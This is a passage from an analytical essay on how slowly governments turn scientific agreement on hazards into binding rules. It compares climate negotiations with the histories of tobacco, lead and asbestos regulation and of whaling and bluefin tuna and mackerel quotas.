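| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18 per cent |

The fall between the second and third rows occurs where the model predicted. It suggests that research that narrows the range may change nothing until the range becomes very small. The results also bear on Dimitrov's claim that agreement about consequences matters most, because players cooperated without knowing exactly how bad the consequences would be, as long as they knew where the danger began.

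Students risking €15 in a single round represent governments poorly. Countries differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, and they can watch one another for decades before the damage comes. The model also predicted that players facing a wide range would buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap chips. The economists compare their setting with one proposed range for the melting of the polar ice sheets, 350 to 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. The concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now about 425.

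Players who face an uncertain threshold contribute more than players who know of no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The 2-degree limit in the Copenhagen Accord may therefore have done some good, although countries promised too little to meet it.

### The case for and against the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement's defenders argue that it works around the lack of consensus on a remedy. Governments agreed on a goal, to keep warming well below 2 degrees and try for 1.5, and left each country to decide how much to cut and how. Nobody had to agree on who should pay or which technology was best, so nearly every country could join, including China and India. Each must submit a new, tougher pledge every five years, and a "global stocktake" compares their joint progress with the goal.

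Some of the evidence supports them. In 2015 UNEP estimated that that year's pledges would lead to warming of 3 to 3.5 degrees by 2100, and it now expects 2.6 degrees if countries fulfil their latest pledges. UNEP also reports that since the Paris Agreement solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and that climate policies have cut emissions (UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). It is unclear how much of this is due to the agreement, because solar panels were already becoming cheaper before 2015, thanks largely to German subsidies and Chinese factories.

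Critics point to total greenhouse gas emissions, which reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), against about 38 billion in 1990. Emissions were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, but the drop was too small to show that they had peaked. UNEP concluded that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5 degrees of warming. Limiting the peak to 1.7 or 1.8 degrees would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent, and present policies, which fall short of those pledges, would lead to 2.8 degrees by 2100.

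The pattern resembles the results of the experiments, in which players proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they contributed. In 2016 Barrett and Dannenberg added a review of pledges, like the one in the Paris Agreement, to a similar game. Players set higher targets and pledged more, but contributed hardly any more. Governments have sometimes done better. The United States met its Copenhagen pledge for 2020, though largely because of the pandemic.

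### The American withdrawals and the next IPCC report

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies and treaties, among them the IPCC and the 1992 framework convention. The country's exit from the Paris Agreement, which he had ordered a year earlier, took effect on 27 January. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice. Trump has called climate change a hoax, so his government rejected the consensus on the hazard itself. American emissions rose in 2025 by the equivalent of 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, a far larger increase than any other country's, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

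The United States had been the IPCC's largest funder, and the panel was soon short of money. Its members were also divided over when to finish its next three reports, which cover climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions. The European Union, small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three by November 2028, when the second global stocktake ends at that year's climate conference. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time.

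The countries that want more time argue that a rushed schedule would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who write for the panel without pay and often struggle to publish in time. The argument has some merit, and one of these countries, Kenya, has no large fossil fuel industry to protect. But many of the poorest countries want the faster schedule, and Saudi Arabia and Russia, which also want more time, gain from any delay in climate policy.

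In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time to agree on the dates for the IPCC's reports. They had narrowed the choice to four schedules, which are listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). Two would deliver every report by October 2028. But the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and by then even the fastest schedule would supply only the report on climate science, the part governments dispute least.

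The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on dates before the end of 2026 (Carbon Brief, *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’*, 2026). In early December governments approved a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027 (Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

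### The conferences in Belém and Antalya

The annual climate conferences make decisions by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In Dubai in 2023, governments agreed for the first time to move away from fossil fuels. In Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries asked for a plan to carry this out, but the final decision did not mention fossil fuels. Governments did promise to triple by 2035 the money for helping poorer countries adapt to a warmer climate.

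A year later in Antalya, Turkey, the hosts again proposed a final text that left out fossil fuels. It kept a reference to carbon capture, which critics regard as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. This time the European Union, Britain, the Marshall Islands, Panama and others refused. The Saudi negotiator, speaking for the Arab states, said that each country should choose among "all solutions", according to Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*. The conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an overall agreement.

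Observers disagree over who was to blame. Ireland's climate minister, whose country held the EU presidency, accused "some oil states" of hijacking the talks. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for a network that campaigns on behalf of developing countries, blames the EU's threat to walk out. It reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text even though it offered them too little money.

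Governments did adopt decisions on narrower matters, such as support for countries struck by climate disasters, and around 80 of them signed a voluntary pledge on electricity use, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). They could not agree on how to measure progress towards the adaptation money promised in Belém. Talks on a programme for cutting emissions also ended without a decision after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The countries that rejected the final text did not object to its acknowledgement that the world would pass 1.5 degrees of warming.

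## Delay between scientific agreement and binding rules: tobacco, lead and asbestos

Governments took between 33 and 82 years after the first strong evidence of harm to adopt a treaty on each of tobacco, lead and asbestos, even though the obvious remedy, once doctors knew that a product was poisonous, was to use less of it or replace it. Climate change is a harder problem, because negotiators still disagree about who should cut emissions and how.

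### Dates and gaps

The first table gives the dates of the same four events for each hazard. The national rule listed is the first that followed the evidence, and each treaty is dated by the year governments adopted it. Lead has two rows because governments dealt with white lead, a paint pigment, separately from lead in petrol.

| Hazard | First strong evidence | Authoritative expert verdict | First binding national rule | First treaty |
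|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1950: studies of lung cancer patients | 1964: US Surgeon General's report | 1962: Italy bans tobacco advertising | 2003: World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco convention |
| White lead in paint | 1839: French study of poisoned workers | No single review | 1909: France bans it in building work | 1921: International Labour Organization (ILO) convention |
| Lead in petrol | 1965: Clair Patterson's measurements | 1977: EPA review of airborne lead | 1971: West German limit | 1998: protocol to the European air pollution convention |
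| Asbestos | 1930: British study of textile workers | 1977: WHO's cancer agency | 1931: British dust rules | 1986: ILO convention |

The gaps, in years, are these:

| Hazard | Evidence to national rule | Evidence to treaty | Verdict to treaty | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 12 | 53 | 39 | More than 180 parties to the treaty, but not the United States |
| White lead in paint | 70 | 82 | – | 63 ratifications, none from the United States, Britain or Germany |
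| Lead in petrol | 6 | 33 | 21 | No country sells it for cars; small aircraft still burn it |
| Asbestos | 1 | 56 | 9 | Many countries still use chrysotile (white asbestos) |

Choosing other dates would change some of these gaps substantially. The 1930 asbestos study dealt with lung scarring and the 1977 verdict with cancer. European Community law limited lead in petrol from 1978, only 13 years after Patterson's measurements, but the table leaves it out because the Community had its own law-making institutions.

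Some of the asbestos rules were weak. The British rules of 1931 required factories to extract asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The 1986 convention banned blue asbestos and most spraying of asbestos but allowed chrysotile, by far the most widely used type.

### Doubt that cigarette companies paid for

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with similar patients who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the 649 men without it. An American study published that year had a similar result. Such comparisons show that smoking and cancer are associated, but they cannot rule out a hidden cause of both. Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the time and a paid adviser to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might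 make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer.

In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered the argument that a gene, not smoking, explained why smokers had more lung cancer. Smokers developed the disease about nine times as often as non-smokers. If a gene explained the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. For example, if one non-smoker in ten carried it, at least nine smokers in ten would have to. Nobody had found such a gene. In 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies had been free to object to proposed members, so they had little basis for calling the committee biased.

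The companies had begun their own campaign ten years earlier, in 1954, when the heads of the largest American cigarette makers and John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that funding science was better than shunning it. The committee publicised sceptics' views and funded research that would keep open the question of whether smoking was harmful. The companies could benefit without proving that cigarettes were safe, because legislators who believed that experts were divided had a reason to wait. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest among academics, and that it undercut public health work and regulation.

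Companies also opposed rules by means that had little to do with the science. The tobacco industry promoted voluntary advertising codes to keep binding rules away, and a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company shows that the industry knew the codes were ineffective (*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*). *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) uses the industry's papers to show that in 1994 the American company R. J. Reynolds set up a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back to fight federal regulation of tobacco, and hid its own part in it.

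Researchers published the first studies of internal tobacco company documents in 1995. In 1998 a legal settlement with American states required the industry's research council to dissolve, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*. Governments then negotiated the WHO convention on tobacco control and adopted it in 2003. The case that smoking causes lung cancer had hardly changed since 1964, but the public had only recently learned what the companies had done. This new knowledge probably helped the treaty, which obliges its parties to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests.

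### Who studied leaded petrol

In 1922 researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. That October a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at ground level on busy streets. An official there wanted to run experiments, but the director of the relevant division objected that they might take a year and advised relying on industry for the data.

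General Motors expected people to distrust its own tests of leaded gasoline, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to run them. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz) traces how the company's control over the bureau's reports grew with each contract. In September 1923 the bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 it had to submit manuscripts to General Motors for comment. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, the new company that sold the lead additive, asked for and received the right to approve them.

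In October 1924 five of the 49 workers at a tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died and 35 fell seriously ill. New York City and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the last death, the US Bureau of Mines reported that the fuel posed no danger to the public. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official with a reputation for independence, then wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the fuel's "complete safety". He did not disclose that he was a consultant to Ethyl, the company that sold the lead additive.

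Ethyl stopped selling its leaded gasoline additive in May 1925, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists to study it. They examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and reported within seven months that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research with public money, but the government left the follow-up to the industry.

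Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, did that work for the next four decades. The lead industry built his laboratory and paid nearly all of his salary, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998). Kehoe considered the lead he found in ordinary people natural, and held that lead caused illness only above a threshold.

Patterson, an American geochemist, had measured the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites and learned to keep stray lead out of his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. Researchers could not detect this excess by comparing ordinary Americans with one another, because all of them had absorbed industrial lead. City air contained about 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre, which was a hundredth of the level Kehoe considered safe but about 2,000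 times the level Patterson considered natural.

Patterson had measured exposure rather than illness, but he had removed the main reason for thinking the usual amount of lead was harmless. He told a Senate hearing in 1966 that people would read the same data differently depending on whether they wanted to sell lead or protect health. Kovarik adds in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that industry executives had also misled the public by claiming that leaded petrol had no alternative.

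### Who had to prove what

The law can allow a product to stay on sale while scientists are unsure whether it is harmful, and sometimes even after they agree that it is. In May 1925, the Surgeon General held a conference on tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and the additive's strongest critic, wanted companies to prove it harmless before they sold it. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, promised that the company would stop selling it if anybody showed "an actual hazard". Under Kehoe's rule, sales could continue until someone proved a hazard, and the industry then controlled most of the research that could have provided that proof. The Surgeon General had told the conference that no federal law would let his service control such a substance, even if it proved harmful.

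By 1972 the Clean Air Act had lightened the burden of proof on American regulators. When EPA proposed limits on lead in petrol that February, it interpreted the act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, few published studies supported the proposal, and the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would back it in public. EPA issued its rule in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1976 against a challenge by Ethyl.

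In 1989, twelve years after WHO's cancer agency concluded that asbestos causes cancer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a phase-out of most uses. The Fifth Circuit federal appeals court struck down most of the order in 1991 because EPA had not shown that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way to control the risk. Evidence that asbestos causes cancer was therefore not enough to uphold the order. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains that Congress removed the test in 2016. In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, giving some companies up to 12 years to comply.

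In June 2025 EPA told the court that it meant to reconsider parts of the new rule, but it dropped the plan three weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). In May 2026 the chemical industry, which was also challenging the rule, stopped disputing EPA's assessment of the risk. A campaigner quoted by Rodgers (2026), in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*, took this to mean that the evidence was "too strong to fight". According to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026), however, the industry dropped the claim because affected companies were already complying with one of the rule's requirements, so winning on that point would no longer have helped them. The industry continued with its other two claims.

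The Fifth Circuit dismissed the whole case on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, neither the companies nor the unions and health groups, which wanted a stricter rule, had proved that the rule injured them. The rule therefore stands, though the court did not decide whether it is lawful. The burden on EPA remains. In the same year another panel struck down the agency's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, holding that the chemicals law does not authorise "anything like a precautionary" principle (Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*).

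### Treaties that one state can block

The Rotterdam Convention, signed in 1998, covers trade in hazardous chemicals. Once the parties list a chemical, exporters must inform importing countries, and each country can decide whether to let it in. The campaign group Environics India points out that listing does not ban a chemical. Every party must still agree to a listing, so any one of them can block it.

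The convention's scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile since the parties' third meeting, in 2006. Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam opposed the listing in 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam opposed it at a later meeting, according to The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos*. Most of these countries mined asbestos or made building materials from it.

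In 2025 the parties again failed to agree on listing chrysotile, along with seven other chemicals. Six meetings have now considered one of these, the weedkiller paraquat, without listing it (Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos*). The 2025 meeting did add two pesticides. The unanimity rule mainly protects products that at least one member has a strong interest in selling or using.

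For comparison, parties to the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants can add a chemical by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus. They met in Geneva during the same fortnight and agreed to eliminate two large groups of industrial chemicals (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 28 April*, 2025). The threat of a vote may have weakened the opponents, but the parties also granted exemptions for particular uses, which would have won over some opponents without that threat. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention plan to meet next in Panama City in April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

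### Harm that stays at home

Smokers, painters and asbestos workers mostly live in the country whose laws allow the product. A government can protect them without a treaty, and gains little if its neighbours protect theirs. States had just as little reason to bargain over deforestation.

The international link in these cases is mainly trade. The ILO's founders argued in 1919 that a country that protected its workers would lose business to countries that did not, which gave governments a reason to agree on common standards. This reason was weak for house painting, which cannot be imported, and the white lead convention was correspondingly mild. The ILO's *Convention (No.13) concerning the Use of White Lead in Painting* (1921) required governments to ban the pigment only inside buildings, gave them six years to do so, and let them exempt railway stations and industrial sites.

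Estonia, Sweden, Poland, Spain and France had joined the convention on white lead in painting by 1926. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning the use of white lead in painting* still does not list the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, China or India as parties. The convention bars all women from industrial painting with lead, a ban the ILO now considers discriminatory. In 2027, governments will discuss merging the convention with other old chemical standards, according to Graczyk (2026), in *Chemicals and the World of Work*.

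Leaded petrol for cars disappeared without a worldwide treaty. The 1998 Protocol on Heavy Metals covers only members of the European and North American air pollution convention. Elsewhere, governments changed their own fuel standards, many of them with help from a 19-year campaign led by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Apart from its health effects, lead also ruins catalytic converters, which clean other pollutants out of exhaust gas, so countries that wanted cars with converters needed unleaded petrol.

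### Countries that acted early

If scientific dispute caused the delays, countries that read the same research should have acted at about the same time. They acted decades apart:

| Rule | Earlier country | Later country | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on white lead in house paint | France, 1909 | United States, 1978 | 69 |
| Ban on tobacco advertising on posters | Norway, 1975 | Germany, 2022 | 47 |
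| General ban on asbestos, with some exceptions | Iceland, 1983 | Canada, 2018 | 35 |
| End of leaded petrol for cars | Canada, 1990 | Algeria, 2021 | 31 |

The countries that acted late had scientists, but each seems to have been slow to regulate where it had an industry to protect. Canada gave up leaded petrol 31 years before Algeria but kept mining chrysotile asbestos until 2011. It stopped opposing the listing of chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention in 2012, as its industry was closing down, although the evidence had not changed much. Germany, which as West Germany had been among the first countries to limit lead in petrol, was among the last in Europe to ban tobacco posters.

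This evidence does not show whether governments delayed because of lobbying or because they honestly judged that a ban would cost too much. Norway grew no tobacco and Iceland mined no asbestos, so early action cost them little. Algeria, by contrast, had to refit its refineries, and poorer countries often lacked the money or staff to do so.

Dispute among scientists explains part of the delay. Reasonable people could doubt the link between smoking and cancer until about 1959. Even if the dispute had lasted until the Surgeon General's report in 1964, it would account for only 14 of the 53 years between 1950 and the adoption of the tobacco treaty in 2003.

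In 1925 most public health experts at the conference on leaded petrol thought the evidence too thin for a ban. But some who defended the fuel in public were less sure in private. Frederick Flinn, who had studied it for Ethyl, wrote to a government official that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", and asked him to keep the remark confidential. Hayhurst privately agreed with a colleague who wanted to end public use of lead, but feared that being so strict would hold back human progress. Public statements from 1925 therefore make the experts' disagreement look larger than it was.

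The table also measures the delay for leaded petrol only from 1965, after four decades in which the industry had paid for nearly all the research. Some governments had acted on the early warnings. New York City banned the fuel for more than three years, and Switzerland banned it from 1925 to 1947. Counted from the 1925 conference, the treaty took 73 years instead of 33. Scientific uncertainty lasted through the extra 40 years partly because the American government had left the research to the companies that sold the fuel.

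## Scientific advice overruled: whaling and fisheries

Governments took decades to adopt treaties on tobacco, lead and asbestos. Whaling and fishing countries adopted theirs much sooner and gave each treaty body a scientific committee, but for years they voted for larger catches than the scientists recommended. In one whaling decision, they allowed far smaller catches than the scientists had advised.

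### From stock estimate to catch limit

Whaling and fisheries bodies follow much the same procedure. Scientists estimate the size of a stock from surveys, catch records and the ages of the animals caught, and work out how much fleets can take without shrinking it. They recommend a limit, and government delegates vote on one. A government can exempt itself from the limit by objecting to it.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), created by a 1946 convention, needs three-quarters of the votes cast to adopt a new limit. Members can exempt themselves by objecting within 90 days, and if one does, its competitors get 90 more days to do the same. Gambell (1993), the commission's secretary, doubted in *International Management of Whales and Whaling* that governments would have approved the convention without this clause. In the 1960s, objections defeated a plan to protect the Antarctic blue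 whale completely, according to *New whaling agreements*, a conservation society's note.

Similarly, recommendations of the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) bind only the members that do not object (European Commission, 2007).

### The Blue Whale Unit

From the 1946/47 season, governments limited the Antarctic catch to 16,000 *Blue Whale Units*, about two-thirds of the pre-war average. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, numbers that yielded roughly the same amount of oil. The limit had little scientific basis. One of the three scientists who proposed it, quoted in Andresen's *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (1993), said his colleagues preferred 16,000 to 15,000 or 20,000 because "it looked more reliable".

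A fleet could fill its units with any of these species, so 16,000 units could mean 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fins or 96,000 seis. Gunners shot blue whales first because one chase after a blue whale brought in as much oil as six after seis. When blue whales became rare, fin whales kept the voyages profitable, and crews still killed any blue whale they met. After the fins declined, the fleets turned to seis. The limit could stay the same throughout because it did not protect any one species.

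The convention also barred the commission from dividing the total among countries, so every fleet raced to take as much as it could before the season closed. Norway and the Netherlands left in 1959 after the whaling nations failed to agree on national shares, and for two seasons the commission set no limit. The UK government's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959) records that Norway had already objected to a 14,500-unit limit. In 1972 the commission replaced the unit with separate limits for each species.

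### The Committee of Three

In the 1950s, most members of the commission's Scientific Committee thought the Antarctic catch limit was too high, but they could not say by how much. In 1961 the commission appointed three outside experts in population dynamics: Douglas Chapman from the United States, Kay Allen from New Zealand and Sidney Holt from the UN's food agency, the FAO. None came from a country with a whaling fleet in the Antarctic. A fourth, John Gulland from Britain, joined later. They applied methods from fisheries research to the catch records and estimated the yield each stock could sustain.

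The commission accepted part of their advice. In 1963 it protected humpbacks south of the equator and blue whales in most of the Antarctic, and said it would bring the total catch limit into line with the science by 1964. When the time came, whaling countries would not accept such a deep cut, and other members would not vote for a limit far above the advice. The chairman of the Scientific Committee threatened to resign. The FAO's representative warned that his organisation would stop cooperating if whalers used its findings merely to deplete the stocks more efficiently.

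At a special meeting in May 1965, the commission agreed to bring the limit below the sustainable yield within three years. It set the 1965/66 limit at 4,500 units, but members still could not agree how to divide it among Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union (NZPA-Reuter, *Antarctic Whaling*, 1965). In 1967 the commission set a limit below the estimated sustainable yield for the first time.

Andresen thinks the more precise advice probably contributed to these cuts, but that the shortage of whales mattered at least as much. The fleets could no longer catch their quotas, and most whaling nations had sold theirs to Japan and the Soviet Union, so the experts gained influence when the industry had less at stake.

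Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, similarly finds that whale scientists formed an epistemic community but shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards. Peterson still credits the scientists with keeping the most extreme options out of consideration, namely the largest catches in the 1940s and 1950s and the strictest protection in later years.

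### Why depleting the whales could pay

The whaling countries' votes helped to ruin their own industry. In a 1973 article in *Science*, the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark showed that ruining it could still be profitable. A whale's owner can leave it in the sea, where it helps the stock to grow, or sell it and invest the money. If hunting costs nothing, the owner makes the most money by hunting until the value one more living whale would add to the stock each year equals the interest on its sale price.

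In the usual model of population growth, a stock of *x* whales grows each year by

G = r × x × (1 − x ÷ K)

Here K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the sea can support, and r is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of food. One more whale adds r × (1 − 2x ÷ K) to the yearly growth. Setting this equal to the interest rate, i, gives the most profitable stock:

x = (K ÷ 2) × (1 − i ÷ r)

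If growth is 5 per cent and interest is 2 per cent, the best stock is 30 per cent of capacity. If interest is 10 per cent, the formula gives a negative number, so the best stock is zero.

Suppose the sea can support 100,000 whales and 50,000 remain, the number at which the stock grows fastest. The table shows the owner's yearly income, measured in whales, including interest on the whales sold at the start.

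| Whales left in the sea | Yearly catch | Yearly income at 2 per cent interest | Yearly income at 10 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 30,000 | 1,050 | 1,050 + 400 = 1,450 | 1,050 + 2,000 = 3,050 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Hunting costs money, and the last whales are the hardest to find, so a fleet would normally stop before it had killed them all. The Blue Whale Unit weakened this protection, because fin whales covered the cost of the voyages on which crews killed the few remaining blue whales. Clark also assumes that one owner controls the whole stock. A fleet with competitors has even less reason to wait, since they may catch the whales it spares.

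The model shows that ignoring the advice could be profitable, but not that the companies calculated this. Gambell attributes the high limits to the companies' demands, which their governments passed on to the commission.

### The moratorium and the rejected catch procedure

In 1974 the commission adopted a scientific procedure that banned hunting any stock well below its most productive size. The procedure required estimates of each stock's original population and maximum yield, which changed so much from year to year that by the early 1980s the scientists could hardly agree on any catch limits. In 1982 the commission set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season as a precaution, and promised to review the decision by 1990.

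Scientists disagreed about whether the evidence justified a global moratorium on whaling. Those from non-whaling countries generally argued that whales should have the benefit of the doubt. The FAO told the commission that there seemed to be "no scientific justification for a global moratorium", since some stocks could withstand hunting. Andresen considers the decision mainly political, though he acknowledges that as a Norwegian he may be biased. The commission's membership had grown from 23 countries in 1979 to 41 in 1983, largely because environmental groups recruited states with no whaling industry. By the end of the decade, 13 of the new members had failed to pay their fees.

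The Scientific Committee then developed a better way to set limits, the Revised Management Procedure. Several scientists designed competing formulas and tested them in computer simulations, and the committee chose the one by Justin Cooke. It uses only past catches and counts of whales from sighting surveys. If a stock is below 54 per cent of its original size, the limit is zero. The commission had made the formula stricter by raising this cut-off from 50 per cent. Above the cut-off, the permitted share of the stock rises in a straight line as the stock approaches its original size. If ten years pass without a new survey, the limit falls each year until it reaches zero.

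At its May 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the commission declined to adopt the finished procedure, although its scientists had recommended it unanimously. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned. He said in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". He pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, because governments still had to agree on humane killing and independent observers.

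A reader's letter in The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, replied that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that the simulations were right, and asked why a minority intent on whaling should dominate the commission. The first objection is weak, since the commission had asked these scientists to do the work. The second is stronger, because scientists can estimate how many whales people can kill without endangering a stock, but they cannot determine whether people should kill whales at all. Andresen answers that the convention's stated aims include the "orderly development" of whaling, so members who oppose all hunting should negotiate a new treaty.

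The commission accepted the procedure in 1994, under strong American pressure, according to Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994). The International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1999* confirms that the commission would not apply the procedure until members had agreed on inspection and observers. The commission has never used it to set a commercial catch limit. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters.

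### Atlantic bluefin tuna

Bluefin tuna can sell for tens of thousands of dollars apiece in Japan. From the 1990s, farms around the Mediterranean fattened wild-caught fish for that market, and catches rose sharply. In 2006, when the catch limit for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean was 32,000 tonnes, ICCAT's scientists advised measures that would reduce the yearly catch there to about 15,000 tonnes. *The Journey from Overfishing to Sustainability for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna, Thunnus thynnus* (Porch, Bonhommeau and colleagues, 2019) describes what followed.

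| Season | Advised catch (tonnes) | Adopted limit (tonnes) | Difference from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 15,000 | 29,500 | 97 per cent above |
| 2008 | about 15,000 | 28,500 | 90 per cent above |
| 2009 | about 15,000 | 22,000 | 47 per cent above |
| 2010 | about 15,000 | 13,500 | 10 per cent below |

The real excess was larger, because fleets left much of their catch unreported. The scientists estimated that boats took about 50,000 tonnes a year up to 2006 and 61,000 tonnes in 2007, four times the advised amount.

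In November 2009, ICCAT cut its 2010 catch limit for eastern bluefin tuna from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. A review panel it had hired had reported that its management of the fish was widely regarded as an "international disgrace", and governments were about to vote on banning all international trade in the fish under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species. The scientific advice had hardly changed since 2006, so the threat to trade explains the timing of the cut better than the advice does. CITES members rejected the ban four months later.

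The estimated weight of adult fish rose from about 150,000 tonnes in the mid-2000s to about 500,000 in 2013. Porch and colleagues call the estimates highly uncertain, but fewer young fish were dying in nets after 2008, presumably because of a larger minimum size. *Expansion of tuna quotas 'step backward' for conservation* (Hood 2017) reports that ICCAT decided in 2017 to raise the catch limit to 36,000 tonnes by 2020, although scientists had found that this could threaten the recovery.

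### European quotas and north-east Atlantic mackerel

In the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) gives governments scientific advice on fisheries. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared this advice with the catch limits that European Union ministers set between 2001 and 2015. About seven in ten limits exceeded the advice, and the limits overall were on average about 20 per cent above it.

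The excess has been greater for mackerel, which several countries share with the EU. Since 2010 their combined quotas have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent, according to The Independent's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse* (2025). ICES advised a limit of 576,958 tonnes for 2025 and expected fleets to catch 755,143. For 2026 it advised only 174,357 tonnes, because the stock had fallen below a critical threshold.

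In December 2025, Norway, Britain, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total mackerel catch of 299,010 tonnes for 2026, 71 per cent above the scientific advice. The Faroese government said this followed ICES principles, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. The figure came from an ICES scenario based on the fishing rate that gives the largest long-term catch, whereas the advice called for a much deeper cut so that the stock could recover. The EU at first followed the advice, then switched to a 48 per cent cut in March 2026 because other countries would not accept a larger one (Agence Europe, *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026*, 2026).

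Mackerel breed much faster than whales, so Clark's formula does not explain these decisions. For a fish whose stock could grow by 30 per cent a year, the most profitable stock is a third of capacity even at 10 per cent interest. The obstacle was dividing the catch. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives the four countries 79.45 per cent of the total, and the EU and Greenland claimed more than the remainder. Even with this deal, the coastal states expected to catch about 107.5 per cent of their own limit, according to World Fishing, or about 321,000 tonnes, 84 per cent above the advice. Russia then gave itself another 67,548 tonnes.

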